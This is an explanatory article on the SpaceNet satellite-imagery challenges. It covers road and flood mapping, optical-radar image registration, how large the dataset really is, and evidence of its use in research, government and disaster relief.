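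The Atlanta images from SpaceNet 4 also came with road labels. In *Road Network and Travel Time Extraction from Multiple Look Angles*, Van Etten, Shermeyer and colleagues (2020) used them to test CRESI at all 27 viewing angles. A model trained on every angle scored above 0.5 for travel time at up to about 32° from vertical on either side, but only about 0.2 at 53°. Between the most overhead view and the most oblique, the road score fell by 65% and the building score by 91%. They suggested that hidden roads are easier to infer than hidden buildings, because the visible stretches on either side show where the hidden part must run.

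### SpaceNet 5 and the unseen city

SpaceNet 5, held in 2019, used travel time instead of distance, with CRESI as its baseline. The dataset covered 2,879 km² and 8,160 km of roads in four cities. Entrants received labelled images of Moscow and Mumbai, and images of San Juan without the labels. The organisers did not name the fourth city until the contest was over. Lewis later reported that it was Dar es Salaam.

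The unseen city counted for 60% of the final score, San Juan for 20%, and Moscow and Mumbai for 10% each. In SpaceNet 3, the organisers had instead split each city's tiles at random, as in the early building contests. The new rules came much closer to the real task of mapping a place without labels.

The winner's best score in any single city was 0.51, according to Van Etten and colleagues, so neither its score in Dar es Salaam nor its weighted final score can have been higher than that. The winning score in SpaceNet 3 was much higher, at 0.67, but part of the difference comes from the change of metric. On tiles of the same size, switching to travel time had lowered CRESI's score by 0.10. Unfamiliar cities probably account for some of the rest.

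TorchGeo, an open-source library for loading satellite datasets, lists the San Juan data as unavailable, so it is hard to repeat the full contest.

### Finding flooded roads and buildings

After a flood, an ambulance following an accurate road map can still end up on a street that is under water. SpaceNet 8, which Maxar led in 2022, combined the two mapping tasks with flood detection. Entrants received images from before and after a flood and had to map the buildings and roads, identify which of them were flooded, and estimate road speeds.

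The data covered 850 km² and about 1,300 km of roads, 15% of them flooded. Hänsch, Arndt and colleagues, in *SpaceNet 8*, describe three areas:

| Area | Size (km²) | Buildings | Flooded buildings | Roads (km) | Flooded roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, after Hurricane Ida (2021) | 741 | 18,892 | 14% | 885 | 17% |
| Germany, after heavy rain (2021) | 66 | 3,723 | 32% | 164 | 21% |
| Secret test area | 43 | 9,000 | 4% | 288 | 7% |

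Labellers marked a road as flooded if water or rubble visibly covered it. Satellite images do not show the inside of a house, so labellers marked a building as flooded if there was water right beside it. They did not guess at anything hidden by cloud.

The baseline came from GeoAI researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre (*GeoAI researchers collaborate on annual SpaceNet 8 challenge*). It consisted of two networks. The first found buildings and roads in the earlier image and estimated speeds, much as CRESI did. The second was a Siamese network, which passes two images through identical branches and compares the results. It labelled pixels as flooded or dry, and each building or road then took the label of the majority of its pixels.

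The scoring for buildings used IoU and treated flooded and dry buildings as separate classes. For roads, Hänsch and colleagues applied APLS twice, once to the network without its flooded roads, to check the routes still open, and once to the flooded roads alone. A model that labeled every road dry could not score well on both.

In the secret area, the baseline reached an APLS of only 0.12 and a mean IoU of 0.42. When the organisers added half of that area to the training data and tested on the other half, the scores rose to 0.45 and 0.66. Performance also fell sharply when they trained on the other two areas and tested on Germany. Even in Louisiana, the predicted roads often stopped just short of a junction, an error that hardly affects IoU but breaks many routes.

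*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on the BRIGHT Challenge, a contest on damaged buildings, and lists SpaceNet 8 as having no test on an unseen event. By the paper's definition, a contest has such a test if its final events or areas are separate from the training data. SpaceNet 8's secret area meets that definition, and Hänsch and colleagues state that the three areas come from three different floods. The listing therefore appears to be wrong about the contest as its organisers designed it.

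The public files may explain the mistake. TorchGeo lists training data from Germany and "Louisiana-East" and test data from "Louisiana-West", which suggests that the test covered a hurricane also used in training. A model that does well on a familiar disaster can still fail on a new one. In the BRIGHT Challenge, the team that led on familiar disasters saw its score fall from 0.513 to 0.069 on two new ones.

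Motoki Kimura, who came fifth in SpaceNet 8, kept the baseline's design and focused on improving the data and models. He removed tiles with labelling errors. When there were two post-flood images, he used the one that looked more like the pre-flood image, which usually excluded cloudy or misaligned ones. He joined neighbouring tiles to create more training examples, and trained his networks to mark road junctions as well as roads, an idea from the runner-up in SpaceNet 5.

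A week before the deadline, Kimura found he could also reuse whole models from earlier contests. He retrained the road model of XD_XD, the SpaceNet 5 winner, on the flood data and gained 0.89 points on the public leaderboard. Models from xView2, a contest on building damage, added 0.32 points for buildings and 0.56 for flooding. His final entry was slow because it combined 35 models. It also often missed floods on unpaved roads, where muddy water looked much like the dry surface.

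Kimura also thought that the scoring punished false alarms in dry areas too heavily. This could happen if SpaceNet 8 scored flooded roads the way SpaceNet 5 scored roads. In SpaceNet 5, a tile with no true roads scored 1 if the prediction was empty and 0 if it contained any road. Under that rule, one false alarm would reduce a dry tile's score from 1 to 0, and most of the secret area was dry. Entrants would then do better to report a flood only when fairly sure of it. Kimura argued that the priority should be the reverse when planning a rescue route, since it is crucial to keep flooded roads out of the route.

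## SpaceNet after the laboratory left, and its influence

In SpaceNet 9, the second challenge after Maxar (now Vantor) took over from CosmiQ Works, entrants aligned ordinary photographs taken before a disaster with radar images taken after it. Radar may be all that is available under cloud, but it is hard to align with a photograph. Comparing before and after images, as entrants did in SpaceNet 8, only works if a street corner has the same position in both. Hänsch, Arndt and colleagues expected SpaceNet 9 to open in mid-2024 (*Introducing SpaceNet 9*, 2024), but it began in April 2025.

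### Why optical and radar images do not line up

Both kinds of image come with map coordinates, but these agree only roughly. In the two areas that Hänsch and colleagues measured, a landmark's coordinates in the two images differed by 30 to 35 m on average.

Part of the reason is geometry. An optical camera places an object according to the direction its light comes from, so the roof of a tall building appears to lean away from the satellite. In a radar image, layover makes the roof lean towards the sensor, as Rotterdam's towers did in SpaceNet 6. If a radar looks down at 45°, the roof of a 20 m building shifts 20 m towards the sensor. In an optical image taken 20° from vertical, the same roof shifts about 7 m the other way. If both sensors look from the same side, the two roofs end up about 27 m apart. The street in front of the building may need no correction, so shifting one whole image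 cannot align both the roof and the street.

The two images also look different. Radar squeezes slopes that face the sensor, leaves dark shadows behind tall objects and adds a grainy noise called speckle. A surface that is bright in one image may be dark in the other, so a program cannot rely on finding patches that look alike. SIFT, a standard matching method that predates the spread of neural networks, works roughly that way. *Evaluating Deep Matching Models for SAR-Optical Image Pairs using the SpaceNet9 Dataset* (Günzel and Schmitt, 2026) found that SIFT's median error on the contest's training images was about 3,000 pixels.

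Entrants had to return a displacement map, which gives the horizontal and vertical distance each pixel of the optical image must move to reach the matching spot in the radar image. The organisers scored the map with tie points, landmarks such as road junctions that had been marked by hand in both images. The error at a tie point is the straight-line distance between the predicted shift and the true one. If a junction should move 60 pixels right and 80 down, a model that predicts 45 and 60 is off by 25 pixels, and one that predicts no movement is off by 100.

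The rules that SpaceNet published with the code convert the mean error in pixels, E, into a score out of 100:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{100}{1 + 0.01 \, E}$$

An error of 25 pixels earns 80 points and an error of 100 pixels earns 50. The formula gives weak entries many points, since a model that did not move the images could score nearly 50. Pixels without a tie point did not count, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model aligned places where people could not find a clear landmark.

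### The contest results

The contest ran for seven weeks. Topcoder's *Cross-Modal Satellite Imagery Registration* reports 406 registrants, of whom 74 submitted entries, and $50,000 in prizes for seven winners.

The organisers' baseline used two neural networks to look for matching points on a grid with 100 m spacing. It then applied RANSAC, which fits transformations to small random samples of the points and keeps the one that matches the most points. Only 59 of 840 points in one area and 81 of 930 in the other fit the chosen transformation. In these early tests, the baseline reduced the average error from 30 to 21 m in the first area but increased it from 35 to 41 m in the second.

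The top five entrants did much better, reducing the error from about 34 m to under 13 m on both the public and the private test data, according to the results paper, *SpaceNet 9* (2026). The best results were 8.5 m on the public data and 6.7 m on the private data. Topcoder gives the error as more than 100 pixels for the baseline and about 22 for the best entries. At 0.3 m per pixel the two accounts agree, and they suggest that the baseline left the test images about as misaligned as they were at the start.

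Most of the top entrants began with image-matching networks already trained by other researchers, discarded unreliable matches with RANSAC, and then estimated how the shift varied from place to place. The last step probably mattered a great deal. Hänsch and colleagues had tried to align each area with a single affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, stretch and skew an image but cannot bend it. Even when they fitted the transformation directly to the hand-marked tie points, the average error was 13 m in one area and 26 m in the other.

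The competitor handreak80 came first. Motoki Kimura, who had finished fifth in SpaceNet 8, came second.

The final test was a fair check on new terrain because entrants had not seen the area, but it used only one pair of images, whereas SpaceNet 7's final test had 21 locations. Another city could easily have produced a different winner or a noticeably different error.

An error of 6.7 m is also still large for work on individual houses. If the outline of a house ten metres square shifts 6.7 m along one side, the old and new outlines have an IoU of 0.20, well short of the 0.5 that most SpaceNet building contests required. Alignment this accurate would direct an analyst to the right part of a street, but software could easily compare a house with its neighbour by mistake.

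The partners do not appear to have announced a tenth challenge as of December 2026.

### Matching without satellite training

Ready-made networks succeeded in SpaceNet 9, which raised the question of how well they work without further training. In *Are Pretrained Image Matchers Good Enough for SAR-Optical Satellite Registration?* (2026), Corley, Stoken and Berton tested 24 of them on the three image pairs whose tie points are public. The best two, XoFTR and RoMa, had a mean error of 3.0 pixels. XoFTR was trained to match ordinary photographs with thermal ones taken at ground level, and RoMa was trained only on ordinary photographs. XoFTR took about 0.4 seconds per pair and RoMa about 5.

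The error of 3.0 pixels is not comparable with the contest's 22. Corley and colleagues tested on the contest's training scenes, and for each network they reported the result from the brightness adjustment that worked best on those same scenes. They also shrank the images to at most 1,024 pixels on the longer side. The scenes are 3.1 to 3.4 km long, so each shrunken pixel covers at least 3 m of ground, ten times the width of an original pixel. If the errors are in shrunken pixels, 3.0 pixels is about 9 m, somewhat worse than the winning 6.7 m.

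Corley and colleagues' paper does not make clear whether its errors are in original or shrunken pixels, but shrunken pixels are much more likely. They fitted one affine transformation to each scene, and Hänsch and colleagues had found that this method left errors of 38 and 64 original pixels even with hand-marked points. Günzel and Schmitt's results also support this reading. They tested one of the same networks, a version of RoMa called MINIMA that was also trained on images from several kinds of sensor, and found a median error of 27.7 pixels, or about 8 m. Corley and colleagues reported 3.4 pixels for it, which would be about 10 m if those were shrunken pixels.

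How researchers applied a network could matter more than which one they chose. When Corley and colleagues changed how they cut the images into tiles, the error of MASt3R, a network designed to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes, fell 33-fold. In another set of tests, replacing the affine transformation with a more flexible one that allows for perspective raised the mean error from 9.7 to 12.3 pixels. The satellite images had already been corrected for perspective, so the extra flexibility probably fitted noise.

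Buildings remained difficult. Günzel and Schmitt found that LightGlue, another network, had a median error of 30 pixels on the ground and 48 on buildings. The gap was small for MINIMA, at 26 and 28 pixels. The errors were larger along the radar's line of sight than across it, as expected from layover. But some of the gap may come from how Günzel and Schmitt measured error. They estimated the correct position of each match from the nearest tie points, so a correct match on a roof could count as an error if those points were on the street.

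These studies complicate the original case for SpaceNet, that satellite mapping needed its own large labelled dataset. In SpaceNet 9, networks trained largely on other kinds of images did most of the matching, and the few hundred public tie points were more useful for testing than for training. But finding the same spot in two images is a more general skill than outlining buildings, so the result may not extend to the earlier challenges.

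### How much data SpaceNet published

When In-Q-Tel gave up leadership of SpaceNet in 2021, Van Etten put the total at about 67,000 km² of imagery, more than 11 million building footprints and about 20,000 km of roads. TorchGeo's documentation repeats the 11 million figure. Nearly all of those footprints come from SpaceNet 7's monthly images, in which each of the 538,073 buildings appears about 21 times on average. In-Q-Tel had described them as "over 10 million labeled buildings", which is wrong if each building is counted once.

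The reported area has the same problem. Van Etten and colleagues give 41,250 km² for SpaceNet 7, but that figure adds up the areas of 2,389 monthly images of 101 places. The places cover about 1,700 km², less than the Rio de Janeiro dataset. SpaceNet 7 was over ten times larger than any earlier challenge only if each place is counted again for every monthly image.

Before SpaceNet 7, Lewis had reported 27,000 km² and about 900,000 building footprints. That area also seems to count some ground more than once. The Atlanta dataset covers 665 km², and its 27 views add up to nearly 18,000 km². If the total included Atlanta only once, the four cities of SpaceNet 2 and 3 would need to cover more than 20,000 km², which is implausible. The footprint total evidently counts each Atlanta building only once.

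| | Published total | Without repeats (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Area before SpaceNet 7 | 27,000 km² | 9,700 km² |
| Area of SpaceNet 7 | 41,250 km² | 1,700 km² |
| Buildings before SpaceNet 7 | 900,000 | 860,000 |
| Buildings in SpaceNet 7 | 11.1 million | 540,000 |

By this count, CosmiQ Works and its partners released images of roughly 11,000 km² of ground and outlines of 1.4 million buildings. Researchers need the repeated images to study viewing angles or construction over time, but a developer who wants a model to recognise unfamiliar buildings has far fewer different examples than the headline total. The road total needs less correction because SpaceNet 3 and 5 together account for nearly 17,000 km, and Atlanta's roads probably make up most of the rest.

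The first release contained 220,594 footprints over about 1,900 km², according to AWS (2016), and the number of different buildings in the collection rose about sixfold in four years. The collection still fell far short of the 60 million labelled images that DigitalGlobe and its partners had foreseen at the launch. Counting every label on every building as an image would bring the total to about 12 million, a fifth of that number. SpaceNet 8 and 9 did not change this much, since SpaceNet 8 added about 32,000 buildings and SpaceNet 9 added only tie points.

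The 60 million figure may have assumed that software or existing maps would supply most of the labels. SpaceNet instead relied on labelling by hand, which was slow but probably worthwhile, at least for roads, given Van Etten's comparison with OpenStreetMap.

### Use in research

By August 2020, people in more than 80 countries had downloaded over 733 terabytes from the SpaceNet repository, and Lewis put the average since 2019 at more than 60 terabytes a quarter. These figures show steady demand, but they are a poor measure of how many people used the data, because one laboratory can download the same large files repeatedly. They may also include other organisations' collections in the repository, such as Functional Map of the World from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

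Van Etten counted more than 100 academic papers that had cited the dataset by March 2021, in addition to eight by the partners. The total is surely higher now. SpaceNet 9 has had little time to attract attention, and the Scopus database listed two citations for *Introducing SpaceNet 9* in the summer of 2026.

Reuse by other benchmarks is better evidence of influence than citations, since a paper may cite a dataset only in passing. The 2018 DeepGlobe contest took its building task from SpaceNet 2 and used the same four cities. PANGAEA, a benchmark for foundation models (large networks trained on many satellite images and then adapted to particular tasks), includes SpaceNet 7. Both use SpaceNet's labels as a standard for comparing methods. ImageNet played a similar role for photographs, on a far larger scale.

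People also reused the winning code after the contests. Lewis counted 28 published algorithms from the first six challenges, 18 for buildings and 10 for roads. The clearest examples of reuse come from within SpaceNet, where the SpaceNet 7 baseline and Kimura's SpaceNet 8 entry both built on earlier winners' code. These examples show that the code still worked years later and that a skilled outsider could adapt it. They are weaker evidence of influence on people who had no connection with the contests.

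In-Q-Tel also pointed to the people the contests attracted. One regular winner, Selim Seferbekov, who competes as selim_sef, went on to win Facebook's $1 million contest on detecting faked videos, although SpaceNet probably revealed his talent more than it developed it. His day job is more relevant because it involved similar work for a commercial map maker. DrivenData, which hosted a later contest he won on overhead images, reported that he worked on automatic map improvements at Mapbox, which supplies digital maps to other businesses. This does not show that Mapbox used his SpaceNet code.

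### Evidence of government and humanitarian use

SpaceNet's backers said from the start that it would serve both security and relief. In the 2016 launch statement, a DigitalGlobe executive mentioned natural disasters, global security threats and public health. Later challenges put more emphasis on disasters, but the tasks still suit both purposes, since a program that finds passable roads can help route ambulances or military convoys.

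There is good evidence that government agencies were interested. Three employees of the mapping agency NGA sat on SpaceNet's advisory council in 2020, and the repository hosted data from a US Special Operations Command contest on three-dimensional city mapping. It is harder to establish whether agencies used the results. Van Etten had linked the road work to national security missions but did not name a mission, agency or software product. In-Q-Tel had access to people who would know, but it had an interest in presenting the project as a success. Secrecy could explain the lack of detail, so the claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

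The SpaceNet dataset's page on AWS lists a paper by Ritwik Gupta and colleagues on using computer vision and radar images to speed up intelligence analysis in the war in Ukraine. The listing does not show that intelligence analysts used the resulting software.

A contract that Vantor won in 2026 to detect changes in satellite images for the NGA is even weaker evidence of SpaceNet's influence. Vantor leads SpaceNet, and the work resembles SpaceNet 7, but companies were selling change detection to governments long before 2020, and Vantor has its own engineers and a much larger archive of images than SpaceNet's. The contract shows that the NGA wants this kind of product, but tracing it back to SpaceNet would require knowing which data or code Vantor used.

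SpaceNet's documented connection to disaster relief is mostly that it used images first released for relief work. Hänsch and colleagues explain that the images in SpaceNet 8 and 9 came from collections that satellite companies had released during emergencies to help relief workers. The contests took place later, so the winning code could not have helped in those emergencies, though it could help in future ones. Its open licence means that a relief group could use it without asking permission. Nobody has to report using it, so its use is hard to trace.
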